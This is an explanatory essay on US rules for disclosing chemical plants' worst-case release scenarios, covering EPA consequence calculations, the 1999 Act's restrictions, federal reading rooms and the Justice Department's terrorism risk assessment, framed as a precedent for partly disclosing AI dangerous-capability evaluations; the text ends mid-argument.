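# Chemical plant worst-case scenarios and federal reading rooms: a precedent for partly disclosing AI risk

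## What is a chemical plant's worst-case scenario, and who was meant to see it?

In the United States, a plant that holds large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Part of the plan, the offsite consequence analysis, is an estimate of how far a release would reach beyond the plant's boundary and how many people live within that distance. Its worst-case scenario is the estimate for the largest release from a single vessel or pipe under unfavourable weather. Congress originally meant the whole plan to be public. Since an Act of 1999, the public has read these analyses mainly on paper in federal reading rooms, government offices where visitors who show identification may read them but not mechanically copy them.

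Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, now face a related choice about how much of their dangerous-capability evaluation results to publish. These evaluations test whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The chemical rules, in use for more than 25 years, offer a precedent for publishing part of what is known about a danger and limiting access to the rest.

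### The accidents and the law

In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Dangerous releases followed at a sister plant in Institute, West Virginia. Representative Ron Klink named both as the background to the law at a February 1999 hearing, published as the House Committee on Commerce's *Internet Posting of Chemical "Worst Case" Scenarios* (1999). He also pointed to everyday accidents, which he put at over 60,000 releases a year, with about 8,000 causing significant harm to people or property and 300 to 400 deaths, mostly of workers and first responders.

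The death toll is uncertain. The National Safety Council's *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* (1999), a guide written for EPA, gives the same average of 60,000 incidents a year for 1987 to 1996, but only 2,565 people killed or injured over the whole decade. Klink's figures imply a higher number from deaths alone. Only 42 per cent of the incidents happened at fixed sites. Many of the others happened in transport, which the plans largely do not cover.

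Congress responded in 1990 by amending the Clean Air Act. Section 112(r) of the amended Act directed EPA to write rules for preventing accidental releases and limiting their effects. EPA issued the main rule in 1996 and gave plants until 21 June 1999 to comply. These rules, Part 68 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, are called the Risk Management Program.

The programme built on an earlier policy, community right-to-know, which requires plants to tell the public about their chemical hazards, partly so that public pressure will lead them to reduce those hazards. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 already required plants with hazardous chemicals above set amounts to file reports. It also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database, begun in the late 1980s, of the toxic chemicals each plant releases, and local emergency planning committees,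 which plan for chemical accidents and answer residents' questions about hazards. The 1990 amendments extended reporting from what plants had released to what they could release if something went badly wrong.

Klink said Congress had told EPA to give people the information they needed to force plants to become safer. According to the National Safety Council, the worst-case scenario was meant to make people aware of hazards and to motivate plants to reduce them. EPA did not limit how much chlorine a plant could keep, but a manager who had to explain a large circle on the local map to neighbours and reporters would have a reason to keep less of it or switch to something else. The Council's guide suggested questions for reporters to ask, such as whether the plant was substituting less hazardous chemicals or cutting the quantities on site.

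Besides disclosing information, owners of the more hazardous processes had to train operators, maintain equipment and review hazards, so the theory was that public pressure would push them further than those duties did.

### What a plan contains

A plan opens with an executive summary and a registration covering the plant's regulated processes, followed by the offsite consequence analysis and a five-year accident history. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2011) require the history to list the date of each serious release, the chemical, the estimated quantity, the known injuries and damage, the cause if the owner knows it, and any changes made after an investigation. The plan then describes the prevention programme, which includes training, maintenance and audits, and the emergency response programme. The owner certifies the whole plan.

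The plans only summarize the worst-case scenario. The owner must keep the description of the vessel involved, and the reasons for choosing that scenario, in separate records. Representative Sherrod Brown told the 1999 hearing that the plans leave out tank locations, plant security systems and methods of causing an explosion or release. Representative Fred Upton, who co-chaired the hearing, described the same data as a chemical-by-chemical analysis of a plant's key release points. That description fits the worst-case scenarios poorly, since one scenario normally covers all the toxic chemicals in a plant's more hazardous processes. Brown's point matters more for what came later, because it means that a reader of a plan learns what a release might do but very little about how to cause one.

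Upton put the number of plants due to file at 66,000 or more. According to the National Safety Council, 44 per cent of the 66,000, or about 29,000 sites, were propane distributors and users. Most of these did not stay in the programme, because the 1999 Act removed flammable fuels that a site uses as fuel or sells at retail (EPA, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, 1999). The 66,000 figure therefore describes the programme as EPA planned it, and the actual programme was much smaller.

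### Calculating the worst case

The federal rules fix most of the assumptions so that results from different plants can be compared. For a toxic gas, the calculation works as follows.

1. The owner finds the largest quantity in any single vessel or pipe, allowing for written procedures that limit how full it may be. Connected vessels do not count together: EPA excludes whatever might drain from neighbouring equipment. A smaller vessel can be the worst case if it is hotter, at higher pressure or nearer the boundary, and its contents would reach further.
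2. The owner assumes that the whole quantity escapes as a gas at ground level within ten minutes. The cause and the probability do not enter into it. Passive safeguards, such as an enclosure, may reduce the release if they would survive the event. Active ones, such as automatic shut-off valves, do not count.
3. The weather is nearly still: a wind of 1.5 metres per second (3.4 miles per hour) and "F stability", meaning air with very little vertical mixing, so that the gas stays concentrated near the ground.
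4. The owner works out how far the gas travels before its concentration falls to the toxic endpoint. This is a level that most people could breathe for an hour without irreversible injury or symptoms that would hinder escape. Owners may use an air-dispersion model or look the distance up in tables in EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009), which stop at 25 miles.
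5. The owner draws a circle of that radius around the point of release and estimates the residents inside it, usually from census data, to two significant digits. The plan also notes the presence of schools, hospitals, prisons, parks and large workplaces.

Take a waterworks that keeps several one-ton containers of chlorine. The worst case is the loss of one container:

2,000 pounds ÷ 10 minutes = 200 pounds per minute

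For that release rate, EPA's chlorine table gives a distance of 3.0 miles in open country and 1.3 miles in built-up terrain, where buildings and trees help break up the cloud. The urban circle has an area of π × 1.3², or about 5.3 square miles. At 2,000 people per square mile (a density invented for this example), the circle contains about 10,600 residents, which would appear in the plan rounded to 11,000.

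The number of containers on the site doesn't affect this result, although ten emptying together would release 2,000 pounds per minute, giving table distances of 4.4 miles in built-up terrain and 9.3 miles in open country. A waterworks that replaced its one-ton containers with 150-pound cylinders would have a worst case of 15 pounds per minute and an urban distance of 0.4 miles. The area of its circle would shrink by about nine-tenths, even if the total stock of chlorine stayed the same. Part of that improvement is real, because one leaking cylinder is a much smaller accident, but the rest comes from the counting rule, since a fire in the storeroom could open many cylinders at once. According to the consultancy Primatech, EPA asked in a request for information whether counting a whole group of small vessels would better represent the true worst case. The website CustomsMobile's copy of the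 regulations still had the single-vessel wording in February 2026.

Flammable chemicals need a different calculation. The owner assumes that the full quantity forms a vapour cloud and explodes, and estimates the distance at which the blast pressure falls to one pound per square inch, enough to shatter windows and partly demolish houses. EPA's simplified formula is

D = 0.0081 × [0.1 × W × (H ÷ 4,680)]^(1/3)

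where D is the distance in miles, W the weight of fuel in pounds and H its heat of combustion in kilojoules per kilogram. The 0.1 is the share of the cloud's energy that goes into the blast, and 4,680 is the matching energy value for TNT. For 50,000 pounds of propane the answer is 0.3 miles. Twenty-five tons of propane thus reaches a tenth as far as one ton of chlorine in open country. Because distance grows only with the cube root of the weight, eight times as much propane would merely double it. The very large circles belong to toxic chemicals.

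The worst-case distance also affected how strictly a process was regulated. A process with no homes, schools or other public places within that distance, and no release in the past five years that had killed or injured anyone offsite, could qualify for "Program 1", the lightest set of duties. Its owner still had to report the worst case and the accident history but did not need the full prevention programme. A shorter distance could therefore save the owner money, whether or not any neighbour looked at the report.

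### The milder scenario

Owners of processes outside Program 1 must also prepare at least one alternative scenario for each toxic chemical and one for flammable chemicals as a group. Each alternative scenario must be more likely than the worst case and, where possible, still reach beyond the plant's boundary. Owners choose the accident from their accident history or from a review of possible failures, such as a split transfer hose, a leaking valve seal or an overfilled tank. Most of the assumptions differ from those used for the worst case.

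| Assumption | Worst-case scenario | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of toxic gas | Everything in the largest vessel or pipe | Depends on the chosen accident |
| Duration | 10 minutes | Depends on the chosen accident |
| Wind | 3.4 miles per hour | 6.7 miles per hour, or typical for the site |
| Air | Very stable (class F) | More mixing (class D), or typical for the site |
| Safeguards that count | Passive only | Passive and active |

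At the waterworks, the alternative scenario might be a connection that leaks 20 pounds of chlorine a minute until a valve closes. Even in worst-case weather, the table distance for that rate is 0.4 miles in built-up terrain and 1.0 mile in open country. The alternative scenario's stronger wind and better mixing would dilute the gas sooner and shorten the distance further. EPA strongly urged communities not to rely on worst-case distances when planning emergency responses, and considered the alternative scenarios a more reasonable basis.

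### How to read the circle

The 11,000 figure is the number of people living inside the circle, not a forecast of casualties. The area is drawn as a circle because nobody knows in advance which way the wind will blow, but a real cloud would drift downwind. If it spread across a 30-degree wedge, for example, it would cover one-twelfth of the circle, or about 900 residents. Not all of them would be seriously injured. At the concentration found at the edge of the circle, most people could still get away after an hour, although those nearer the plant would breathe in much more of the chemical.

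The other assumptions mostly have the same effect. EPA acknowledged that its worst-case weather is rare and unlikely to last long. Quest Consultants' *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* objects on engineering grounds that a real leak depends on the storage pressure and the size of the hole, which the ten-minute rule leaves out. The Chlorine Institute's *Guidance on Estimating the Area Affected by a Chlorine Release* calls the prescribed assumptions, in most cases, "highly unlikely to occur". The Institute represents the industry, but EPA's own caveats are similar on this point.

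Distances also vary with the method used to calculate them. In one of EPA's worked examples, the distance for a release of 307 pounds of toxic vapour per minute in an urban area was 2.9 miles in the agency's tables, 1.3 miles in the widely used ALOHA model and 1.0 mile in another model. A circle with a radius of 2.9 miles has more than eight times the area of one with a radius of 1.0 mile, and the population inside grows roughly in proportion. EPA considered any result beyond six to ten miles a very coarse estimate.

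A worst-case scenario can still understate the danger. EPA warned that unusual temperatures, pressures or weather could make an actual release worse than calculated. The population count covers residents but not commuters, and several vessels can fail at once.

Even with better modelling, the calculation would measure only hazard, which is the harm a chemical could do, and not risk, which is how likely that harm is. The National Safety Council pointed out that a well-run plant and a badly run one will have similar hazards if they hold the same quantity of the same chemical. A resident who wants to know whether the local plant is safe also has to look at its accident history and prevention programme, or ask the manager.

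### The intended readers

Section 112(r) made the plans public, with no restrictions by profession or place of residence. In January 2025, EPA's *Accessing RMP Data* still described the plans (RMPs) as available to the public by statute. Brown expected fire and emergency crews to prepare from them, workers and neighbours to propose safety improvements, and communities to use them in zoning decisions. Timothy Gablehouse, who chaired the local emergency planning committee in Jefferson County, Colorado, wanted the worst case to lead people to consider prevention and emergency response rather than dominate public discussion.

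EPA thought the longest distances would be most useful to the committees for comparing plants. A figure of 14 miles might be badly wrong, but comparing it with another plant's 2 miles would still help a committee decide which plant needed attention first. Representative Michael Bilirakis, Upton's co-chair at the 1999 hearing, saw a danger in making plants easy to compare, because once the plans were on the internet, someone could search and rank them to select targets.

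## What did the 1999 law restrict, and how do the reading rooms work?

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) shared Bilirakis's concern and warned that the searches could come anonymously from anywhere in the world. EPA responded by posting the plans without sections 2 to 5, which hold the offsite consequence analyses. But anyone could still request those sections in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress closed that route with the 1999 Act, which became law on 5 August. EPA and the Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the federal rule that carries out the Act, gives this history in its preamble.

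The Act controls how certain people may hand out certain documents. It leaves the facts in those documents much freer than the documents themselves.

### The restricted documents

Section 3 of the 1999 Act restricts the parts of a risk management plan that evaluate worst-case or alternative scenarios, along with any electronic database that EPA builds from those parts. It does not cover the plan's executive summary, and owners decide what goes into that. In 2000, EPA and the Department of Justice found that some of the summaries on EPA's website contained every item from the restricted sections, while others contained little or none. The two agencies considered the summaries less dangerous than the full analyses because such uneven material is hard to search or compare. Their main concern was aggregation, which means combining separately available facts into a searchable or ranked whole.

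For one year, the Act barred the release of the analyses, and of any ranking of plants derived from them, under the Freedom of Information Act. During that year the public could see the analyses only in a form that hid each plant's name and location. In the same period the President had to assess the security risk of posting the analyses on the internet and the safety benefit of disclosing them, and then issue regulations on public access. The bar would stay in place if the regulations came out within the year; otherwise, both it and the ban on disclosure by officials would end. Congress had therefore made openness the default, and the executive branch had to issue the regulations in time if it wanted to keep the restriction.

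Congress also required those rules to let any member of the public read paper copies for a "limited number" of plants anywhere in the country. The President could choose the number but could not restrict readers to plants near their homes.

### Who may not disclose them

The ban on disclosure applies to covered persons, meaning federal, state and local government employees, the staff of government contractors, members of bodies responsible for preventing or responding to chemical accidents, and researchers approved by EPA. Volunteer firefighters and members of local emergency planning committees are covered. Read literally, the definition includes every government employee, even those whose jobs have nothing to do with chemicals, such as public school teachers.

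Officials may obtain the analyses for "official use", which means government action to prevent, plan for or respond to accidental releases. State and local officials can get them for plants in their own state, and for plants elsewhere if they ask EPA. They may also share their own state's analyses with officials in neighbouring states. In EPA's published examples of official use, a planner may consult the analyses when making zoning decisions and compare local plants with similar ones elsewhere. An official may not show the restricted pages on an overhead projector at a public information event, or give them to a private party in a lawsuit over an accident.

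The ban covers statewide and national rankings of named plants that a covered person derives from the analyses. It does not cover rankings of a smaller area, so a county official may tell residents which plants in the county present the greatest danger. It also does not cover rankings based on other data. According to EPA and the Department of Justice, a state may rank plants using similar or even identical figures if it obtained them without using the restricted documents.

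A covered person who wilfully breaks the ban faces a fine but not imprisonment. The agencies read "wilfully" as requiring the government to show that the official knew the disclosure was unlawful. EPA gave the maximum fine as $5,000 for an individual and $10,000 for an organization. Each plant counts as a separate offence, and the total for one person or organization cannot exceed $1 million in a calendar year. An individual would reach that cap after leaking the analyses of 200 plants, so the maximum criminal fine would be the same for leaking all 15,000 or so then in the programme. The rule as codified in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), adds civil liability under the Clean Air Act's general enforcement section.

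### What a visitor may do with handwritten notes

The ban does not apply to private citizens, because a clause on the Act's scope limits its restrictions to covered persons. EPA confirmed that private individuals and companies may distribute even the restricted sections. Visitors to a reading room rarely have the chance to do so, because they can take notes but cannot take the paper copies away.

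Suppose a resident copies down "chlorine, 2,000 pounds, 1.3 miles, 11,000 residents" from the analysis for the waterworks described earlier. She may read those figures out at a council meeting, give them to a newspaper or post them online. She may also collect figures for other plants on later visits, pool them with her friends' notes and publish a national ranking, which a state emergency official could not lawfully do with the same material. Her legal duties concern how she obtains the notes. She must stay within the monthly quota, sign a truthful certificate and copy only by hand.

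Even if she works for the government, she could still publish the waterworks figures in her own words, because the Act restricts covered persons only from passing on the information in the form of a risk management plan or EPA's database. A statewide or national ranking would be riskier. The agencies told industry members of state emergency commissions that the restrictions apply to them only when they act for the commission. The same reasoning ought to protect a teacher who visits a reading room on her own time, although this is not explicit in the Act or the rule.

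Several people who commented on the draft rule saw handwritten notes as a loophole. EPA and the Department of Justice replied that Congress had prohibited mechanical and electronic copying in one part of the Act but not handwriting, and that access would be much less useful if visitors had to rely on memory. They also considered notes less dangerous than copies, because notes lack the authority of a government document and would take a great deal of time and effort to turn into a large database.

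### Other lawful routes to the same facts

The owner of a plant may publish its analysis without restriction. The ban then no longer covers the document, and officials may hand it out too. The owner has to notify EPA, which keeps a public list of such plants. By August 2000 about 1,000 plants, or roughly one in fifteen, had notified EPA. Citing security, EPA and the Department of Justice decided to publish the list but not to supply the analyses, so readers have to get them from the plants. Anyone may also ask a plant that is not on the list, but EPA notes that owners do not have to hand over their plans.

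States may also release data on the consequences of chemical accidents if they collected it under their own laws, although the Act overrides state laws that conflict with it. EPA has said that states may put this data online. A state willing to pay to collect the figures again could therefore lawfully build the kind of searchable database that the Act bars federal officials from releasing.

Congress also required each plant, except those with only Program 1 processes, to hold a public meeting by 1 February 2000 to discuss its plan, including a summary of the consequence analysis. Small businesses could post a summary instead. Meetings held in the year before the Act also counted. Owners had to certify to the FBI by 5 June 2000 that they had complied. The requirement applied only once, and plants that joined the programme after June 1999 were exempt.

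### The date of the rule and the size of the quota

The Justice Department and the EPA published the regulations on 4 August 2000, one day before the deadline, as Part 1400 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Attorney General Janet Reno and EPA Administrator Carol Browner had signed them on 31 July. The regulations took effect on publication so that officials would keep access to the analyses without interruption.

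EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 filing under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and an EPA filing from 2022 both give the rule's publication date as 8 August 2000. Both cite volume 65, page 48108 of the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, but that page is dated 4 August 2000, so the later date is wrong. Publication on 8 August would have missed the deadline by three days. Under the 1999 law's wording, the exemption from the Freedom of Information Act would then have expired for good, and officials would have been free to disclose the analyses at least until the rule appeared.

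The quota is ten plants per person per calendar month. Some commenters asked for a lower limit, such as ten a year, but the agencies declined, so any account that gives the quota as ten a year is using the rejected figure. The Code of Federal Regulations still gave the monthly limit in August 2026. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed that February, concerns Part 68, which sets the duties of plants, and not Part 1400, which contains the quota.

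The agencies set the limit at ten analyses a month after looking at where the plants were. Of the counties that had any, 82 per cent had ten or fewer, so most residents could read about every plant in their county in one visit. The limit also had to slow down anyone who wanted to copy the whole collection. One person reading ten analyses a month would need 125 years to cover 15,000 plants, but a group of 125 people could do it in one year, so a commenter suggested applying the limit to organizations. The agencies concluded that they could not, because Congress had guaranteed access to "any member of the public".

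### A visit to a reading room

Part 1400 requires at least 50 reading rooms across the United States and its territories, and the government has set up 55.

1. The visitor finds a room on EPA's list. All of them are in federal buildings. EPA runs some and the Department of Justice runs others. In the north-west, for example, EPA's *Region 10 Reading Rooms* lists EPA rooms in Anchorage and Seattle and Justice Department rooms in Boise and Portland. Only the room at EPA headquarters in Washington takes visitors without an appointment.
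2. For the other rooms, the visitor phones ahead. The Department of Justice's *Chemical Hazard Information* page gives a toll-free appointment line. When the system began, EPA asked for at least three days' notice. The caller gives a name, telephone number and address, and names the plants whose analyses he or she wants to read.
3. Staff print the requested plans. EPA assumes that a typical visitor reads ten plans of 20 pages each.
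4. At the room, the visitor shows photo identification issued by a government agency, such as a driving licence, then signs a sheet and certifies that he or she has not exceeded the quota that month. A false certificate can bring criminal penalties.
5. The visitor reads the plans and may take notes, while staff watch for photography or other mechanical copying.
6. When the visitor has finished, staff shred the paper.

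The visitor can return during the month to reread the same ten plans. EPA estimates that each visit takes about an hour of the visitor's time and two hours of staff time.

The sign-in sheets are the main check on the quota, but a weak one. Staff look through their own room's sheets for the month to see whether the visitor's name already appears. The agencies decided against a national database, partly to avoid creating a file on each reader, so only the signed certificate stops a person from using up the quota in one city and starting again in another. In 2000 the agencies promised to check a sample of sheets and reconsider if the system did not work. Rooms keep the sheets for up to three years, in date order and not indexed by name, and law enforcement officers may consult them in an authorized investigation.

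Commenters proposed simpler arrangements, such as mailing paper copies on request. The agencies refused because people could get around any check on where they lived by giving a false address, and because anyone could scan a copy once it had left the building. They also expected that requiring people to appear in person with identification would deter some people who wanted the information for an attack.

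Analyses of local plants do not count towards the limit of ten. A federal reading room must show visitors the analysis for every plant in the district of the local emergency planning committee where they live or work, and for any plant outside the district whose worst-case or alternative scenario reaches into it. Visitors need to prove their home or work address, for example with a pay stub. The draft rule had left this extra access to local bodies, but the agencies added it to the federal rooms after commenters warned that many local committees were inactive or short of money.

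### The part that went online

The rule also let EPA post some items from the restricted sections on its website. The agencies sorted the items by how useful they would be for choosing a target or planning a release.

| Subject | Online | Paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Concentration and physical state | Name |
| Release | Duration of the worst case | Type of accident, quantity and rate; duration of the alternative scenario |
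| Surroundings | Wind speed, air stability, terrain | |
| Calculation | Model used; endpoint for flammable chemicals in the worst case | Endpoint for flammable chemicals in the alternative scenario |
| Safeguards | Passive and active systems | |
| Consequences | | Distance, residents, public places, environmental sites, maps |

Readers can learn little about a particular plant from much of the online column. The duration, wind speed and air stability, for example, are usually the standard values described earlier, and the agencies were comfortable posting several items because they were fixed and widely known. The safeguard details are more useful, since a resident can ask why one plant has an enclosure around its tank and another does not.

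Commenters wanted at least the chemical's name online. The agencies refused, citing "mosaic" concerns that items harmless separately can reveal something sensitive together. For the waterworks, a reader who knew that the chemical was chlorine, that the vessel held 2,000 pounds and that the terrain was built-up could look up the 1.3-mile distance in EPA's published tables, then estimate the population from census data. Withholding only the distance and the population would therefore have protected very little.

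### Checking an address

A resident who does not know whether any plant is close enough to affect them can start with the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, an EPA service that checks one address at a time. A "vulnerable zone" is the circle drawn for a plant's worst-case or alternative scenario. The user submits the address of a home, school or workplace, and EPA replies either that it might lie within at least one such circle or that it might not. The reply omits the plant's name, the chemical and the distance, but includes directions to places with more information.

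The Act did not require this service. The agencies added it because they expected people to pay more attention to a simple answer about their own address than to a table of technical data. Some commenters feared that it would frighten residents and lower property values, given how unlikely the worst cases are. The agencies kept the service, promised to explain its limits alongside each answer, and changed its name from "Risk Indicator System" because it shows hazard, not risk.

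Others worried that the service would reveal the distances. The agencies answered that a reply does not show whether an address is near the edge of a circle or which plant is at the centre. That is true of a single reply, but someone who submitted many addresses could in principle find where the answer changed from yes to no. This would have been slow under the original design, which sent replies by email, usually within two working days. EPA planned to open the service by 5 October 2000, and EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page still listed it in April 2026. According to the 2025 filing, all its users now access it online.

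### What local committees may do

The rule encourages, but does not require, local emergency planning committees and fire, police and planning departments to let people read the analyses for their district. Unlike a federal room, a local committee need not check identification, limit how many plants a person can read about, or keep a record of readers. It may also serve people from outside the district, such as someone thinking of moving there. Like the federal rooms, it cannot give out copies. State agencies may offer the same access, but because they hold the analyses for far more plants, they must verify that the reader lives or works in the district concerned.

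Some commenters objected that this let people read the analyses without leaving a record. The agencies accepted the risk because most committees have only a few plants to show, and because heavier procedures would have discouraged them from taking part. Committees were already hesitant, and some had not asked EPA for analyses they could lawfully have because they feared prosecution. A national organization of fire officials also strongly opposed putting fire departments on the list. EPA still expected about 1,000 committees to offer access within three years, but later inquiries found hardly any readers.

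To reassure local officials, the rule confirms that they may tell the public what the analyses contain, in speech or in writing, provided they do not use the format of sections 2 to 5 or of EPA's database. A fire chief may write to a resident that the waterworks' worst case reaches 1.3 miles and takes in about 11,000 people, but may not photocopy the page with those figures. How much an official must change the format is less clear. The draft rule had told officials only not to "replicate" it, and the agencies removed that word so that nobody would think a minor change of layout was enough. They suggested asking whether other people could easily compile the new version into a national database. An answer at a public meeting would clearly be acceptable, but a spreadsheet of every plant in a large county might not be, and the agencies left such cases to later guidance.

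### What became of the Act's other requirements

The reading rooms opened, and EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* still listed them as available in May 2026, but other parts of the Act fared worse.

EPA had 180 days, until 1 February 2000, to set up a system for giving the analyses to qualified researchers, including those from industry and public interest groups. The researchers would see the plants' names but could not republish what they received. Six months after the deadline, EPA and the Department of Justice were still devising the system. Part 1400 only authorizes EPA to provide the analyses to researchers under that system, and the 2025 filing, which estimates how much time each group of users spends on the arrangements, has no category for researchers. Neither EPA's account of the rules nor the Code's gives any sign that the system ever opened. Approved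 researchers would be the readers best able to compare plants across the country and find out whether disclosure reduces accidents.

The Act also required EPA to create a central database that the public could read on screen but not copy. It set no deadline, and the rule again changed the duty into something EPA "is authorized" to do. According to the 2025 filing, people who want to see an analysis must visit a reading room, where staff print it for them, so the database was not serving the public 26 years after Congress ordered it.

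The Attorney General had to send Congress an interim report by August 2000 and a final one by August 2002 on how vulnerable chemical plants were to criminals and terrorists, and on whether the rules had led to safer designs. The Department of Justice was still working on the study at the first deadline. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, had to submit two further reports, one on changes to the fire code for liquefied petroleum gas and the other on the information that plants give to local emergency crews. Neither the rule nor EPA's later filings record whether Congress received any of these reports.

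The law also required the President to re-evaluate the regulations by August 2005 and, if he left them unchanged, to publish a notice in the *Federal Register* explaining why. The regulations stayed unchanged: the 2026 text of Part 1400 in the Code of Federal Regulations lists only one source, dated 4 August 2000. EPA's 2025 history of the rule mentions no re-evaluation or notice, so it is unclear whether a President ever decided to keep the quota and the paper copies or whether they stayed in place without a decision.

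## Would posting the scenarios have made attacks more likely?

The quota and the paper copies are based on a judgment by the Department of Justice. In January 2000, President Clinton divided the work that the 1999 Act required between two agencies. The Attorney General had to assess how much posting the analyses on the internet would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, while EPA had to assess how much disclosure would encourage plants to prevent accidents. The Department of Justice's 49-page *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity*, dated 18 April 2000, concluded that posting would increase the risk.

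The argument is reasonable for one kind of attacker, an outsider who wants to kill as many people as possible and has no particular plant in mind. But the Department never estimated how much the risk would rise, and because EPA did not post the analyses, nobody could compare the number of attacks before and after posting.

### The Department's reasoning

The Department of Justice based its assessment of the risk on trends in terrorism and on past cases, as it and EPA explained when they proposed the reading-room rule. Terrorists increasingly aimed to kill large numbers of people, and criminals were trying more often to obtain or produce weapons of mass destruction. Such weapons are generally hard to get, but a chemical plant already holds dangerous material, often close to many homes, so a terrorist might think it easier to cause a release there than to build a weapon. The Department therefore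 called the risk of an attempt in the foreseeable future "both real and credible".

A rise in cases involving weapons of mass destruction may be weak evidence that more people wanted to poison a city. The federal definition of these weapons covers explosive and incendiary devices as well as poison gas, germs and radiation. An ordinary bomb can therefore qualify, and the rise the Department saw could consist largely of bomb plots.

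There were few past cases. According to the Department, no criminal or terrorist had yet caused a release at an American industrial plant, but law enforcement had twice in the previous two years caught domestic groups planning one. Abroad, foreign militaries and some terrorist groups had caused releases with bombs or other explosives. A later Center for Nonproliferation Studies study for the Department of Homeland Security shows one such attack on its cover, the 1995 Serbian strike on a fertilizer plant in Kutina, Croatia. These cases are good evidence that some attackers see a plant as a weapon, but they don't help much in judging the effect of a public database, since an army at war has its own ways of finding a fertilizer plant.

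The Department then picked out 13 items in the restricted sections that would help someone choose a target or make a release worse. It sorted nearly all of them into three groups.

| Information | Risk if posted | The Department's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences: distance, residents, public places, environmental sites, maps | Greatest | Readers could compare plants and choose the one where a release would do most damage |
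| The release: chemical, quantity, rate, duration, type of accident | Lower, but appreciable | Readers would get a rough outline of what a release involves |
| Safeguards: passive and active | Least | Attackers were unlikely to use the information or could easily get it elsewhere |

The Department's ranking makes sense only if it was worried mainly about how an attacker would choose a plant, and much less about what he would do there. Otherwise it might have ranked safeguards as the most sensitive, since they stand between an attacker and a release. A focus on how an attacker would choose a plant also fits the plans themselves, which offer little help in causing a release.

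### Searching, ranking and anonymity

The Department accepted that much of the information was already public, but argued that posting the analyses would give terrorists "one-stop shopping" among 15,000 plants. It said nothing then available to the public was as complete or as easy to use.

According to the proposed rule, about 560,000 facilities had to report their hazardous chemicals to some 3,200 local emergency planning committees. To rank sites nationally from those reports, someone would have to approach the committees one by one, pick out the most dangerous sites from hundreds of thousands of others, and calculate how far a release from each could reach and how many people lived within that distance. With EPA's database, the same person could produce the ranking by sorting a column.

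The argument that posting the scenarios would make attacks more likely is much weaker for a single plant, because someone already interested in a particular waterworks could use published tables to work out the area a worst-case release might reach. The restriction makes it harder to find out which of the country's waterworks have unusually many people living nearby.

The Department's other main concern was anonymity. Anyone, including agents of hostile countries, could read the scenarios on a website without giving a name, so the Department thought the internet did not allow the kind of monitoring that would deter some criminals.

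The reading rooms probably hinder ordinary criminals far more than foreign agents, though the Department named both as reasons for the restriction. A member of a small domestic group might well avoid a federal building where staff record names, but a hostile government could send people with clean records or pay analysts to work from public sources.

Angela Logomasini of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, accepted the threat but thought the remedy too weak. In *Internet, EPA and Terrorism* (2000), she calculated that 1,000 volunteers reading ten analyses a month could copy all 15,000 in less than two months. They would have to copy only part of each form, because EPA planned to put the answers to 22 of its 55 questions online. Her arithmetic is right, but EPA and the Department of Justice were relying on the effort involved and the lower authority of handwritten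 notes, so the disagreement was about whether anyone would organize the volunteers. She also wrote, incorrectly, that the analyses gave the number of deaths and injuries an accident could cause, when they give the number of residents inside a circle.

### What an attacker could find without the plans

One commenter on the proposed rule objected that the Department had shown only that the analyses would be helpful to a terrorist, not that posting them would increase the risk. The agencies answered that posting the analyses would increase the risk of a terrorist using the helpful information in them, because that information was not otherwise available.

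That answer covers the use of the information, but predicting more attacks also requires assuming that a lack of information is holding attackers back. If they lack the will, the materials or the skill instead, a better list of plants would change very little. The Department's evidence on this point was indirect. It said that terrorists had become more ambitious and that a plant might look like an easy way to cause mass casualties.

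Many attackers would not need the posted scenarios to choose a target. A large refinery is visible from the road. An employee with a grievance has only one plant in mind and already knows the site, including the tank locations and security arrangements that the plans omit. The Department itself observed that terrorists prefer certain targets, such as military, federal and infrastructure sites, and they would have reasons to choose those however large an area a chemical release could reach.

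That leaves the outsider who wants to cause the most casualties and cannot do the calculations himself. He would have to be unable to use a printed table yet able to plan and carry out an attack on an industrial site. That combination is possible, because the two tasks take different abilities. The Department's case is therefore strongest for a group with experience of violence and no technical training. That is a narrow category, but a single successful attack could be very serious.

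By 2000, some organizations had already published their own databases of worst-case scenarios. The agencies pointed out that outside estimates were often wrong because they used incomplete or inaccurate information. That is a good reason for residents to want the official figures, but a weaker reason to withhold them for security. EPA thought coarse distances were good enough for local committees comparing plants, and they would be just as useful to someone choosing a plant to attack.

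### Accidents and plots in numbers

For its half of the work, EPA counted about 1,900 serious accidents that plants in the Risk Management Program reported from mid-1994 to mid-1999. The accidents caused 33 deaths, 8,300 injuries, and more than $1 billion in direct damage to the plants, and 221,000 people were evacuated or told to shelter. That is about 380 serious accidents and seven deaths a year, compared with one foiled plot a year and no successful attack.

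These figures suit this purpose better than the National Safety Council's totals for the decade to 1996, which included many transport incidents. The Council's count of 2,565 deaths and injuries also looks incomplete, since the plants in the programme alone reported more than three times as many in half the time.

On any of these counts, accidents were much the more common danger. But there are several things that counting cannot settle.

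Twenty years without a successful attack would not quite rule out a risk that most people would find alarming. If the chance of one were one in seven each year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of none in twenty years.

The harm per event also differs. The accidents killed an average of 6.6 people a year over the five years counted. An attack that killed 1,000 people, a number assumed only for the arithmetic, would match that average if it happened once in 150 years. But accidents can be catastrophic too. The five-year count includes nothing like Bhopal, and an accident that killed 3,000 people once in 500 years would add six deaths a year, nearly doubling the average. A comparison that includes rare disasters for attacks has to include them for accidents too.

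The decision in 2000 did not depend on the total risk of attack anyway. It depended on how much posting would add. Suppose full disclosure led plants to make changes that cut accidental deaths by a tenth:

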